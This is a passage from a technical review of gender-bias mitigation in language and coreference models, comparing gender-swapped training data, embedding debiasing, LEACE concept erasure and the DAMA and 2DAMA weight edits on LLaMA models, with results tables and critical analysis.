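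The formula for the target doesn't undo the swap in the output, whereas EquiLM does. It averages the prediction for "he" after "The man said" with the prediction for "he" after "The woman said", as if "he" were a neutral word. This target alone would weaken gender agreement, but the student also learns from the actual next word in each training text, which usually has the right gender.

To measure bias, the researchers used 10,195 sentence beginnings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who". They counted how many continuations contained mostly male or mostly female language, then divided the smaller count by the larger. A score of 1 means equal numbers, while 60 male texts and 30 female ones give 0.5. The table shows the average over 18 groups of professions, with perplexity on WikiText-2:

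| Model | Perplexity | Gender balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.17 | 0.561 |
| Student, ordinary training | 40.88 | 0.492 |
| Student, averaged target | 41.11 | 0.576 |
| Student, swapped texts added | 40.93 | 0.748 |
| Student, both | 41.73 | 0.892 |

The averaged target alone helped only a little. Gupta and colleagues point out that the student still learned biases from the original training texts. The missing step in the formula probably also limited the improvement. A beginning about an animator contains no gender words, so the swap doesn't change it, and the target keeps the teacher's preference for "he" or "she". Adding swapped texts addresses this because the student then trains on texts about animators of both genders.

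The combination nearly balanced the two genders and raised the student's perplexity by only 2%. Gupta and colleagues also retrained the full-sized GPT-2 with swapped texts and a target that kept the larger probability. The model's gender balance rose from 0.561 to 0.884, but its perplexity rose by almost 10%, to 27.61. Volunteers rated generated texts on a six-point scale, giving the less biased GPT-2 an average of 2.71 and the original 3.01.

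The researchers checked 500 of the swapped texts by hand and found errors in 22 (4.4%). This check covered only the training data, and neither the balance score nor perplexity separately measures the pronouns that the finished models write.

The improvement in generated text didn't carry over to other tasks. Gupta and colleagues used the models to predict people's professions from their biographies, then compared how often the predictions were right for men and for women. The average gap was 0.100 for the ordinary student and 0.102 for one trained with swapped texts and the larger-probability target, and accuracy was about 82% for both. A simpler method, deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs." from the biographies before training the classifier, reduced the gap to 0.066 with almost no change in accuracy. Tests of gender associations in the models' internal representations gave mixed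 results, and some associations became stronger.

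## Coreference systems trained on gender-swapped text

In the distillation experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts did more to balance the genders than averaging the teacher's predictions. Two groups had independently published this method in 2018, mainly for coreference systems. Zhao and colleagues introduced it alongside WinoBias, and *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) called it counterfactual data augmentation, the name most researchers now use. Besides bias, both groups measured ordinary coreference accuracy, which the GPT-2 experiments did not measure.

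### Symmetry as a tendency

Augmentation changes a model's training data and leaves its design alone. If D is a set of texts x with correct answers y, and c is the word swap, the model trains on

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

A coreference system groups expressions that refer to the same thing, and swapping the genders in a text leaves these groups unchanged. If "the doctor" and "he" belong together in the original, "the doctor" and "she" belong together in the copy. The system therefore learns invariance, because it should find the same groups in both texts. This is compatible with gender agreement, since the system never has to choose between writing "he" and "she". A language model trained on the same texts has to make that choice, so it learns equivariance, where the next word changes along with the rest of the text.

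To see why the swap removes stereotypes and keeps agreement, suppose the training texts link "doctor" to "he" 80 times and to "she" 20 times, "king" to "he" 50 times, and "queen" to "she" 10 times.

| Link | Original texts | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| doctor – he | 80 | 100 |
| doctor – she | 20 | 100 |
| king – he | 50 | 60 |
| queen – she | 10 | 60 |
| king – she | 0 | 0 |

After augmentation, "doctor" no longer appears more often with one pronoun than the other, but "king" still never appears with "she". As with EquiLM, this depends on the list of words to swap. If "king" were missing from it, the copies would contain 50 kings referred to as "she". Like EquiLM, augmentation also has difficulty with facts that differ by gender, because it adds a copy of "The pregnant patient said that she" with "he" in place of "she".

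The main difference is that training on gender-swapped text does not guarantee a symmetric model. When every text is paired with its gender-swapped copy, associating doctors with men does not improve predictions on the training data overall. Training therefore pushes the model towards symmetry, but some asymmetry may remain.

### Swap rules and "Queen Elizabeth"

Lu and colleagues compare a naive swap, which replaces every listed word, with a grammatical swap that has two refinements. One of them changes "her" to "him" or "his" depending on its part of speech. Augmentation, unlike EquiLM, can make this distinction because it works on finished sentences.

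The other refinement concerns names. The naive swap turns "Queen Elizabeth said she was pleased" into "King Elizabeth said he was pleased", and a system trained on such sentences would learn to link women's names to "he". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word unchanged if it belongs to the same coreference group as a proper noun. Human annotations in the training data mark "Queen Elizabeth" and "she" as the same person, so the program changes neither.

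Because of this exception, a sentence in which a named male president is later called "he" gets no counterpart with "she". News text is full of named office-holders, so the rule probably preserves some of the stereotypes that augmentation should remove. The exception can also make a pronoun harder to resolve. "John thanked the woman because he was grateful" becomes "John thanked the man because he was grateful", where gender no longer identifies John. The annotation still links "he" to John, so the system has to learn from the context that the person giving thanks is the grateful one.

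Zhao and colleagues instead use a program that replaces each name with a code, keeping the same code throughout a document, and then swaps the gendered words. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house". The sentence about gratitude becomes "E1 thanked the man because she was grateful", where "she" can only refer to E1. Pronouns still agree with their antecedents, but the system can no longer learn anything from the name, including the person's likely gender.

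To build their dictionary, Zhao and colleagues showed crowdworkers every distinct expression in a part of OntoNotes. Five workers judged whether each expression was male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. A program then extracted replacement rules by comparing the originals with the rewrites. Lu and colleagues chose their pairs by hand, and some are odd because they change the job as well as the gender, such as "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses".

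Any list of words to swap also has gaps. In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) found swapped sentences in which the pronoun had changed but a rare noun such as "spinster" had not. Swapping is harder still in languages with more grammatical gender. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one method, which converts sentences between masculine and feminine forms one word at a time, as unsuitable for complex sentences that involve coreference.

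### The first results, on three older systems

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule-based sieve, a statistical system from 2013 with many hand-designed features, and a neural system from 2017. All three predate BERT, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Across the three systems and both types of WinoBias sentence, F1 averaged 21.1 points higher on sentences that fit a stereotype than on those that contradict one.

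The systems could easily have learned this from their training data. In OntoNotes, more than 80% of the people and groups referred to with gendered pronouns are male, and expressions for men are more than twice as likely to contain a job title as expressions for women.

The researchers retrained the statistical and neural systems with up to three changes: codes in place of names, gender-swapped copies of the texts, and debiased resources. For the neural system, the debiased resource was a set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) with much of the gender information removed from gender-neutral words. For the statistical system, it was Bergsma and Lin's list with the male and female counts made equal. They left the sieve unchanged because it has no training stage.

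| System | Changes | OntoNotes F1 | Gap, harder sentences | Gap, easier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | none | 67.7 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Neural | names coded | 66.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Neural | names coded, debiased embeddings | 66.5 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Neural | names coded, swapped copies | 66.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Neural | all three | 66.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Statistical | none | 61.7 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
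| Statistical | names coded | 61.3 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Statistical | names coded, balanced list | 61.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Statistical | names coded, swapped copies | 61.0 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Statistical | all three | 61.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Sieve | none | 57.0 | 39.2 | 21.3 |

With all three changes, the gaps nearly disappear, and OntoNotes F1 falls by 1.4 points for the neural system and 0.7 for the statistical one. Almost all of the neural system's loss appears when codes replace the names. Adding swapped copies lowers its F1 by another 0.2 points, which is small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues report that the neural system scores 66.4 on an anonymised version of the benchmark, so the scores may be lower partly because the test documents contain less information.

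These scores are from the development half of the data. On the test half of OntoNotes, the neural system scored 67.2 originally and 66.5 after full debiasing, and the statistical system scored 64.0 and 63.6. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) later reported a similar result: combining debiased embeddings with swapped data cut a gap of 29 points to 2.1 without a significant loss on OntoNotes.

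The smaller gap doesn't mean that the neural system got better at resolving pronouns overall. On the harder WinoBias sentences, its F1 rose from 49.4 to 62.8 where the stereotype was misleading but fell from 76.0 to 63.9 where the stereotype pointed to the right person, so the average hardly changed. On the easier sentences in the test half, its average fell from 82.9 to 78.2, though this could be chance, since Zhao and colleagues ran each system only once. The statistical system's average on the same sentences rose from 63.1 to 69.7.

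Zhao and colleagues balanced the gender list by equalising the male and female counts for every noun phrase, so it no longer marked even "king" as male. A system that relied on the list for gender agreement lost only 0.1 F1 on OntoNotes. Either its other features supplied the missing information, or few answers in OntoNotes depend on it.

The researchers also took systems that had not trained on swapped text and tested them on a gender-swapped version of OntoNotes. The neural system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9 and the statistical system's from 61.3 to 60.3. Mistakes in the swapping may explain some of the drop. The small losses suggest that swapping gendered words makes coreference only slightly harder, if at all, and that stereotypes matter much less in ordinary text than in sentences designed to expose them.

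### Swapped text compared with debiased embeddings

Lu and colleagues measured bias with 20 short sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". A neural coreference system scores each possible link, and their bias measure is the average size of the difference between the scores for "he" and "she" over a list of occupations. Because each sentence mentions only one person, the measure shows how strongly a system associates a job with a gender, not how often it links a pronoun to the wrong person.

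| System | Method | OntoNotes F1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, 2017 | none | 67.20 | 3.00 |
| Neural, 2017 | debiased embeddings | 67.10 | 2.03 |
| Neural, 2017 | swapped copies | 67.40 | 1.03 |
| Neural, 2017 | both | 67.10 | 0.51 |
| Neural, 2016 | none | 69.10 | 2.95 |
| Neural, 2016 | embeddings debiased before training | 68.82 | 2.50 |
| Neural, 2016 | embeddings debiased after training | 66.04 | 0.90 |
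| Neural, 2016 | swapped copies | 69.02 | 0.93 |
| Neural, 2016 | swapped copies, embeddings debiased before training | 68.50 | 0.72 |
| Neural, 2016 | swapped copies, embeddings debiased after training | 66.12 | 2.03, favouring women |

Training on gender-swapped copies removed about two-thirds of the bias in both systems and left accuracy almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also used the 2017 system, but here the names stayed in the text and F1 did not fall. This supports the view that the coded names, rather than the symmetry, caused most of the loss in the earlier table.

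Debiasing the embeddings was less reliable. The 2016 system adjusts its embeddings as it trains, so it relearned much of the bias that had been removed before training. Removing the bias after training lowered F1 by about 3 points, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to the old embeddings. Combining this later correction with swapped text produced a bias in favour of women.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model on WikiText-2. Its perplexity rose from 83.39 to 84.03 (0.8%) with the grammatical swap and to 83.63 with the naive one. They attribute the naive swap's lower perplexity to chance. Both increases are well below the 4.1% that Basu and colleagues found for EquiGPT2 on WikiText-2, although the models and word lists differ too much for a direct comparison. The naive swap also removed more bias, 85% compared with 46%, possibly because the grammatical rules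 exempt many words to protect names.

### Pretrained models

Later researchers applied the method to pretrained models such as BERT, which learn from a large body of text before training on a particular task. The researchers could then debias a model once and use it for many tasks.

Fatemi and colleagues took RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and continued its training on 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, together with gender-swapped copies. In one version they updated the whole model. In another, called GEEP, they froze the model and learned only new embeddings for 303 professions. They then trained each version briefly on pronoun resolution and tested it on Winogender and on 273 ordinary Winograd sentences.

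Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, trained BERT and ALBERT, a more compact relative, from scratch on Wikipedia with gender-swapped copies. They compared this with increasing dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and uses no information about gender. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation, where zero means no relation.

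*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second. It adds a gender-swapped copy of each pair and trains BERT to represent the two sentences as equally similar before and after the swap. This combines augmentation with a penalty like Garg and colleagues'. *MABEL* compares its method with FairFil, an earlier one that also trains on swapped sentences.

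The table gives one general coreference score and one bias result for each model. The scores are comparable only within a study. Webster and colleagues, for example, score yes-or-no decisions about pairs of expressions, an easier task than finding whole groups.

| Study | Model | General coreference score | Bias result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatemi and colleagues | RoBERTa | 50.1% (Winograd) | 50.9% right on Winogender |
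| | whole model retrained | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| | GEEP | 52.7% | 64.5% |
| Webster and colleagues | BERT Large | 93 F1 (OntoNotes pairs) | correlation 0.37 |
| | more dropout | 88 | 0.10 |
| | swapped copies | 92 | 0.25 |
| | ALBERT Large | 92 | 0.50 |
| | more dropout | 91 | 0.21 |
| | swapped copies | 91 | 0.12 |
| He and colleagues | BERT | 73.5 F1 (OntoNotes) | WinoBias gaps 32.8 and 12.5 |
| | FairFil | 71.8 | 32.4 and 14.0 |
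| | MABEL | 73.5 | 23.7 and 3.4 |

The results of Fatemi and colleagues are little evidence of whether training on gender-swapped text damages coreference resolution, because RoBERTa began at the level of guessing and had no accuracy to lose. The gains on the Winograd sentences are also small enough to be due to chance, given the size of the test. Their other experiments are more informative. Retraining the whole model lowered its average score on eight language-understanding tasks from 86.5 to 80.2. When they retrained it on the same sentences without swapping any words, the average still fell to 81.4, so most of the loss came from retraining on a narrow set of texts.

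GEEP was worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical when it trained on swapped sentences, scoring 50.5, compared with 59.6 when it trained on unswapped ones. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that mismatches like the one with "spinster" contributed to the drop.

Webster and colleagues found that training on swapped text lowered coreference F1 by one point in both models. Increasing dropout lowered BERT's score by five points, even though dropout doesn't target gender, so a loss in coreference after debiasing isn't necessarily a loss of gender agreement. They also trained existing models further on only the swapped sentences. This sometimes overcorrected, so that the models tended to link "she" to jobs that are mostly male.

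MABEL left OntoNotes F1 unchanged and, unlike the 2018 neural system, improved overall accuracy on WinoBias. F1 on the harder sentences rose from 54.0 to 61.2 where the stereotype was misleading and fell only from 86.6 to 84.9 where it helped. The extra training on sentence meaning may explain part of this result. FairFil lost 1.7 points on OntoNotes without clearly reducing either gap, so swapped text alone doesn't ensure a good result.

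MABEL's unchanged score is surprising because its word list pairs "his" with "her" and omits "him", so swapping turns "saw her" into "saw his". The model probably relearned any agreement it had lost when He and colleagues then trained the coreference system on ordinary OntoNotes text. The score therefore measures what a debiased model can recover with further training.

Retraining a debiased system on the original texts could bring back some of the bias. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa coreference system on OntoNotes with gender-swapped copies, which reduced its WinoBias gap from 6.6 points to 2.3. They then froze the language model and retrained the layers above it on the original texts. The gap rose to 3.7, still well below the 6.1 of an ordinary system retrained the same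 way. Replacing names with codes did not help by itself, leaving a gap of 7.3.

### Does symmetry break coreference?

These results contradict the broad claim that gender symmetry damages coreference. Several systems became much more symmetric, and their general coreference scores fell by a point or less. But the results don't refute the narrower prediction that EquiLM will misuse "his" and "her", because augmentation avoids the causes of that failure. The swapping rules can replace "her" with "him" or "his" as the grammar requires, and can keep names consistent with their pronouns. A coreference system also only has to link pronouns that someone else has written.

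Training also lets a model learn to use other evidence, which averaging can't do. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) compares the two methods in a coreference system built on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. Retraining on swapped text reduced the WinoBias gaps to insignificant levels. Averaging ELMo's representations of each test sentence and its swapped copy, without retraining, was less effective and left a gap on the sentences that require world knowledge.

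In *Transforming Dutch*, van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) tested a Dutch coreference system on documents in which they had replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that "mother" became "parent". F1 fell from 55.6 to 51.4. They then continued the system's training on documents with the same replacements and with gender-neutral pronouns. This raised F1 on the altered documents to about 54.5, recovering roughly three-quarters of the loss. Some of this gain must come from the system's exposure to the codes in training. On the original documents, where names and nouns still revealed gender, the retrained system scored only 0.6 points lower than before.

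Replacing all third-person pronouns in the training data with tags for their grammatical role gave worse results. A system trained this way from the start resolved 76.5% of masculine pronouns, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary system. It never saw a real pronoun during its coreference training, so the lower score may be due more to unfamiliar words than to missing gender.

The strongest reason for caution is that WinoBias and overall OntoNotes scores can hide a loss of gender agreement. van Boven and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and therefore counted separately how many third-person singular pronouns the system linked to at least one correct antecedent:

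| Pronoun in the test documents | F1 | Pronouns resolved |
|---|---|---|
| *hij* (he) | 51.3 | 88.4% |
| *hen* (gender-neutral) | 49.1 | 75.9% |
| *die* (gender-neutral) | 48.4 | 57.5% |

A difference of about 2 points in F1 corresponds to 12.5 percentage points of pronouns, and a difference of about 3 points to 31. If OntoNotes behaves similarly and the whole loss fell on gendered pronouns, the 1.4 points lost by Zhao and colleagues' neural system could reflect failures on 8–15% of them. The 0.2 points lost after adding swapped copies would reflect failures on at most about 2%. Adding swapped copies therefore still looks nearly harmless, but "no significant loss" on OntoNotes is less reassuring than it sounds.

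There is little evidence on current models. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that plain word swapping often makes language models worse, because the swapped sentences are too simple and unlike natural text. They have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the rewrites about which the smaller model is most uncertain. In tests on five models, the newest of which was the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this method reduced bias and preserved language modelling better than plain swapping, but they did not measure its effect on coreference.

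Repeating the 2018 tests on a current model would not settle the question either, because large models may have seen WinoBias during training, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns. A better test would use new sentences like "Anna told Peter that he had won", where only gender identifies the winner, and score the same model before and after training on swapped text.

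## Removing gender from a model's internals, wholly or selectively

Researchers can edit a trained model directly instead of changing its training text. They find where the model's internal vectors represent gender and erase it there. Some methods erase all the gender information they find, while others try to keep factual gender information.

### Hard and soft debiasing

The approach is older than current language models. In 2016, many programs used word embeddings that gave each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) compared the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", in embeddings trained on Google News. They found that one direction, the gender direction g, accounted for most of the differences.

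Their strict method, hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralising removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along g. Equalising makes the two words of a pair identical except along g, where it puts them at equal distances on opposite sides:

e₁ = ν + c g and e₂ = ν − c g.

Here ν is the pair's average vector without its gender component, and c is chosen so that both vectors have length one.

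The result has the same symmetry as the word swap. Reversing g exchanges the two words of every pair and leaves neutral words in place, so each neutral word is equally close to both words of a pair. For example, "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also give an example of a distinction that equalising removes. People can "grandfather" a regulation, but they don't "grandmother" one, so a language model should assign the first phrase a higher probability. EquiLM would have the same problem if this pair were on its list, because it would have to make both words equally likely after "The committee voted to".

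Soft debiasing is the relaxed version. It looks for a linear transformation T of the vectors that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²,

where W contains the vectors of all words and N those of the neutral words. The first term keeps the similarities between words close to their original values. The second penalises neutral words for lying along the gender direction. A very large λ has the same effect as neutralising, and the researchers used 0.2.

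They tested both methods by generating 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y" and asking crowdworkers which ones reflected a stereotype. Hard debiasing reduced the share of stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6%, while soft debiasing was less effective. Neither method changed the score on any of three standard tests of word similarity and analogy by more than 0.4 points. Soft debiasing therefore left more bias without a measurable benefit, though none of the tests was designed to detect losses like the one with "grandfather".

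Neither method can handle gender that depends on the sentence, because "nurse" has the same vector in "The nurse said his shift was over" as in every other sentence.

### Separating two kinds of gender in BERT

In models such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence, so it can contain both a stereotype and a fact from the context. Limisiewicz and Mareček's 2022 method is meant to separate the two.

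They first measured how much a noun affects the choice of pronoun by taking the logarithm of P("he")/P("she") with the noun visible and subtracting the same quantity with the noun hidden. Across three models, "nurse" averaged −1.84, so revealing the word multiplied the odds of "she" by about six.

They then trained a probe, a small program that detects specific information in a model's vectors. It rotates the vectors into new coordinates and learns how strongly each one reflects stereotype and factual gender. The stereotype signal is the effect of a stereotyped noun on a hidden pronoun, and the factual signal is the effect of a visible pronoun on a hidden noun. The full filter blanks every coordinate that reflects the stereotype, while the selective filter keeps those that reflect factual gender more strongly.

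To test how well the models still predicted pronouns, the researchers hid one pronoun in each of 8,908 passages from GAP, a coreference dataset built from Wikipedia, and had the models fill it in. The pronoun usually refers to someone named in the passage, so its gender is easy to infer. Unlike WinoBias, this test can therefore detect a loss of useful gender information.

The table shows the results with the most layers filtered, which was four for BERT Large and two for the others. The effects of nouns are mean squares of the measure above. They should be low for neutral nouns such as "nurse" and high for gendered ones such as "queen".

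| Model | Filter | Effect of neutral nouns | Effect of gendered nouns | Pronouns right | Feminine pronouns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | none | 0.099 | 1.363 | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| | full | 0.033 | 0.061 | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| | selective | 0.010 | 0.292 | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| BERT Base | none | 0.504 | 6.177 | 73.2% | 71.2% |
| | full | 0.102 | 2.213 | 59.7% | 48.7% |
| | selective | 0.145 | 2.965 | 62.0% | 54.9% |
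| ELECTRA | none | 0.367 | 1.360 | 65.2% | 62.4% |
| | full | 0.073 | 0.048 | 48.5% | 24.9% |
| | selective | 0.101 | 0.488 | 69.1% | 66.1% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that removing gender information can make models less accurate on pronouns. The full filter lowered accuracy in all three models, mostly on feminine pronouns. In ELECTRA, accuracy on feminine pronouns fell to 24.9%, while accuracy on masculine ones rose from 68.0% to 72.1%, apparently because the model defaulted to "he" when it had less gender information.

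The selective filter avoided the loss in BERT Large and ELECTRA. It made ELECTRA more accurate than before, and Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest this is because stereotypes had been causing errors. In BERT Base, however, it recovered only a small part of the loss. The filters also lowered accuracy on hidden words of all kinds by three to seven percentage points, so some of the damage was not specific to gender.

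### What LEACE removes

Later methods replace the trained probe with a formula. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all linear correlation between a model's vectors and a chosen concept while changing the vectors as little as possible.

Let x be an internal vector with an average of zero, z the concept, and b the covariance between them. LEACE finds the matrix P that minimises the expected value of ‖Px − x‖² subject to Pb = 0. It does this in three steps:

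1. Rescale the vectors so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
2. Remove the directions that correlate with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling.

If the concept has only two values, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. The result can be written as

Px = x − b (bᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (bᵀΣ⁻¹b),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. The term bᵀΣ⁻¹x is the best linear estimate of the concept, so LEACE subtracts exactly what that estimate contributes.

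After the edit, a linear classifier trained on the vectors can do no better than one that ignores them. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions, including the later layers of a language model. The original paper, *LEACE* (2023), also describes a smaller edit that requires the concept's true value for every example, which a language model doesn't have when it continues a text.

The same formula shows what happens to factual gender. If f is the covariance between x and factual gender, LEACE turns it into

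Pf = f − b (bᵀΣ⁻¹f) / (bᵀΣ⁻¹b).

Removing the stereotype signal leaves factual gender information intact only if bᵀΣ⁻¹f = 0, meaning the two signals are at right angles after whitening. The more closely they align, the more factual gender information the model loses. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, only 36% of the squared covariance with factual gender remains.

### Editing Llama with DAMA

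In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) applied erasure to the weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of models. Their method, DAMA, edits feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately.

To choose the layers, they added noise to the profession in a prompt and then restored the original output of one layer at a time. This showed which layers brought back the preference for "he" or "she". They concentrated on layers in the upper middle of the model, which seemed to carry less factual gender than the early ones. DAMA edits each chosen layer as follows:

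1. Run prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and record the vector that enters the layer's final weight matrix.
2. For each prompt, search for the layer output that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they".
3. Find the directions in which the recorded vectors best predict these gendered outputs.
4. Multiply the weight matrix by a projection that removes those directions.

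The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

To measure the effect, the researchers used professions that people had scored for factual and stereotypical gender, from −1 for female to 1 for male. They fitted the equation

P("he") − P("she") = a_s × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + constant.

The stereotype slope a_s should be near zero. The factual slope a_f should stay high, because "he" should be more likely after "waiter" than after "waitress".

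In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, DAMA reduced the stereotype slope from 0.235 to −0.005, but it also reduced the factual slope by nearly 90%, from 0.320 to 0.038. Fine-tuning the same model to predict random pronouns kept more of the factual slope (0.261), but it left a stereotype slope of 0.144 and almost doubled perplexity, from 26.1 to 51.1.

DAMA also lowered overall accuracy on WinoBias. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures for overall accuracy and the stereotype gap, assuming equal numbers of pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

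| LLaMA size | Overall accuracy | Stereotype gap | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 59.1% → 57.3% | 40.3 → 31.5 | 79% → 73% | 39% → 42% |
| 13B | 70.5% → 66.4% | 35.7 → 31.1 | 88% → 82% | 53% → 51% |
| 30B | 71.0% → 63.7% | 36.0 → 26.7 | 89% → 77% | 53% → 50% |
| 65B | 73.3% → 71.1% | 35.7 → 27.2 | 91% → 85% | 55% → 58% |

Limisiewicz and colleagues think accuracy fell because the models lost a stereotype that often led to the right answer. That can explain the losses on pro-stereotypical sentences. But losing the stereotype should help on anti-stereotypical sentences, where it is misleading, yet the 13B and 30B models got slightly worse on them. Lost gender agreement can't explain this, because gender never identifies the right person in WinoBias. If those small declines aren't chance, the edit also damaged something else that coreference depends on.

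The damage to other abilities was mostly small. Perplexity rose from 26.1 to 28.9 in the smallest model and changed by about 6% or less in the others. The largest model lost 6.2 percentage points on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Sparing factual gender with 2DAMA

Limisiewicz and colleagues designed 2DAMA (2025) to keep the factual signal. It combines DAMA with a version of LEACE that skips certain directions.

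Their starting point is a theorem about ordinary LEACE. It states that erasing the stereotype signal leaves the covariance with factual gender exactly as it was, under two assumptions:

- The two signals are independent of each other once the internal vector is known.
- The vector correlates with the two signals through orthogonal directions.

The formula for Pf shows that the directions need to be orthogonal after whitening. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) makes the same point about a related method. Suppose two coordinates with equal variance have a correlation of 0.5, and the stereotype covaries only with the first and factual gender only with the second. The directions are orthogonal, but LEACE still changes the factual covariance from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1).

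Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model. One probable reason is that either signal can make a model choose "he" or "she", and the researchers measure both signals through the layer outputs that produce those pronouns.

2DAMA therefore gives up the guarantee. It splits the signals into orthogonal dimensions, measures how strongly each one covaries with stereotypical and factual gender, and uses a threshold t to decide which to erase.

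The paper's description of this rule appears to be reversed. The text proposes erasing dimensions whose correlation with factual gender is t times higher than their correlation with the stereotype, which would erase the information the method is supposed to protect. A figure caption gives the opposite rule, that a dimension stays if its stereotypical covariance is below the threshold. The results fit the caption if the threshold is a ratio, so that a dimension stays when its stereotypical covariance is less than t times its factual covariance. Raising t then preserves more factual gender, as the researchers report.

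The experiments mostly used t = 0.05. At this setting, 2DAMA kept only 12 to 22 dimensions in each of the 12 edited layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender.

The table compares the methods on three models. The ratio is the factual slope divided by the stereotype slope, so a higher value means more selective gender information. The table swaps the paper's labels for the two ARC columns because scores on older models suggest that the higher figure belongs to the easy questions.

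| Model | Method | Stereotype slope | Factual slope | Ratio | WinoBias gap | Perplexity | ARC, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 | 33.6 | 21.28 | 70.2 / 42.5 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 1.42 | 27.3 | 21.51 | 69.8 / 42.8 |
| | DAMA+LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 | 22.9 | 23.81 | 68.3 / 41.2 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 | 22.9 | 23.66 | 67.5 / 42.0 |
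| Llama 2 13B | original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 | 35.0 | 19.68 | 72.6 / 46.8 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 1.62 | 26.4 | 18.94 | 71.6 / 45.0 |
| | DAMA+LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 | 26.5 | 19.67 | 71.3 / 46.4 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 | 27.0 | 19.90 | 71.2 / 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 | 36.8 | – | 67.1 / 39.9 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 1.30 | 20.3 | – | 64.6 / 38.1 |
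| | DAMA+LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 | 18.8 | – | 63.0 / 39.8 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 | 18.7 | – | 63.5 / 37.9 |

2DAMA keeps more factual gender than DAMA+LEACE in every model, but it also keeps more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, plain DAMA weakens both signals by about the same proportion, so the ratio of factual to stereotypical gender barely changes. DAMA+LEACE raises this ratio to 1.87, and 2DAMA only to 1.49.

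### A better trade-off, or less erasure?

Comparing 2DAMA with a blend of two models is fairer than using the ratio. The blend would average the predictions of the original Llama 3 (weighted 31%) and DAMA+LEACE (69%). The slopes come from a linear regression on the probabilities, so the blend's slopes are the same weighted average of the two models' slopes. Its stereotype slope would be 0.140, the same as 2DAMA's, and its factual slope would be 0.212, slightly above 2DAMA's 0.209. By this measure, the selective method has no advantage in Llama 3 over erasing less.

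The same calculation gives a different result for Llama 2. A blend with the same stereotype slope as 2DAMA would have a factual slope of 0.183 in the 7B model, compared with 0.187 for 2DAMA, and 0.182 in the 13B model, compared with 0.206 for 2DAMA. The 7B difference could be noise, since repeated runs of DAMA on the original LLaMA varied by about as much. The 13B difference is a real improvement if results for that model are equally stable.

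The WinoBias results are more favourable to 2DAMA. In Llama 3, its stereotype gap is 18.7 points, whereas choosing at random between the original model and DAMA+LEACE for each question, in the same proportions, would give an expected gap of about 24.5. In both Llama 2 models, 2DAMA's gap is about a point smaller than such a blend's would be. However, the 2025 paper doesn't report overall WinoBias accuracy, so the smaller gaps could partly reflect mistakes on sentences the models used to get right, as happened with DAMA.

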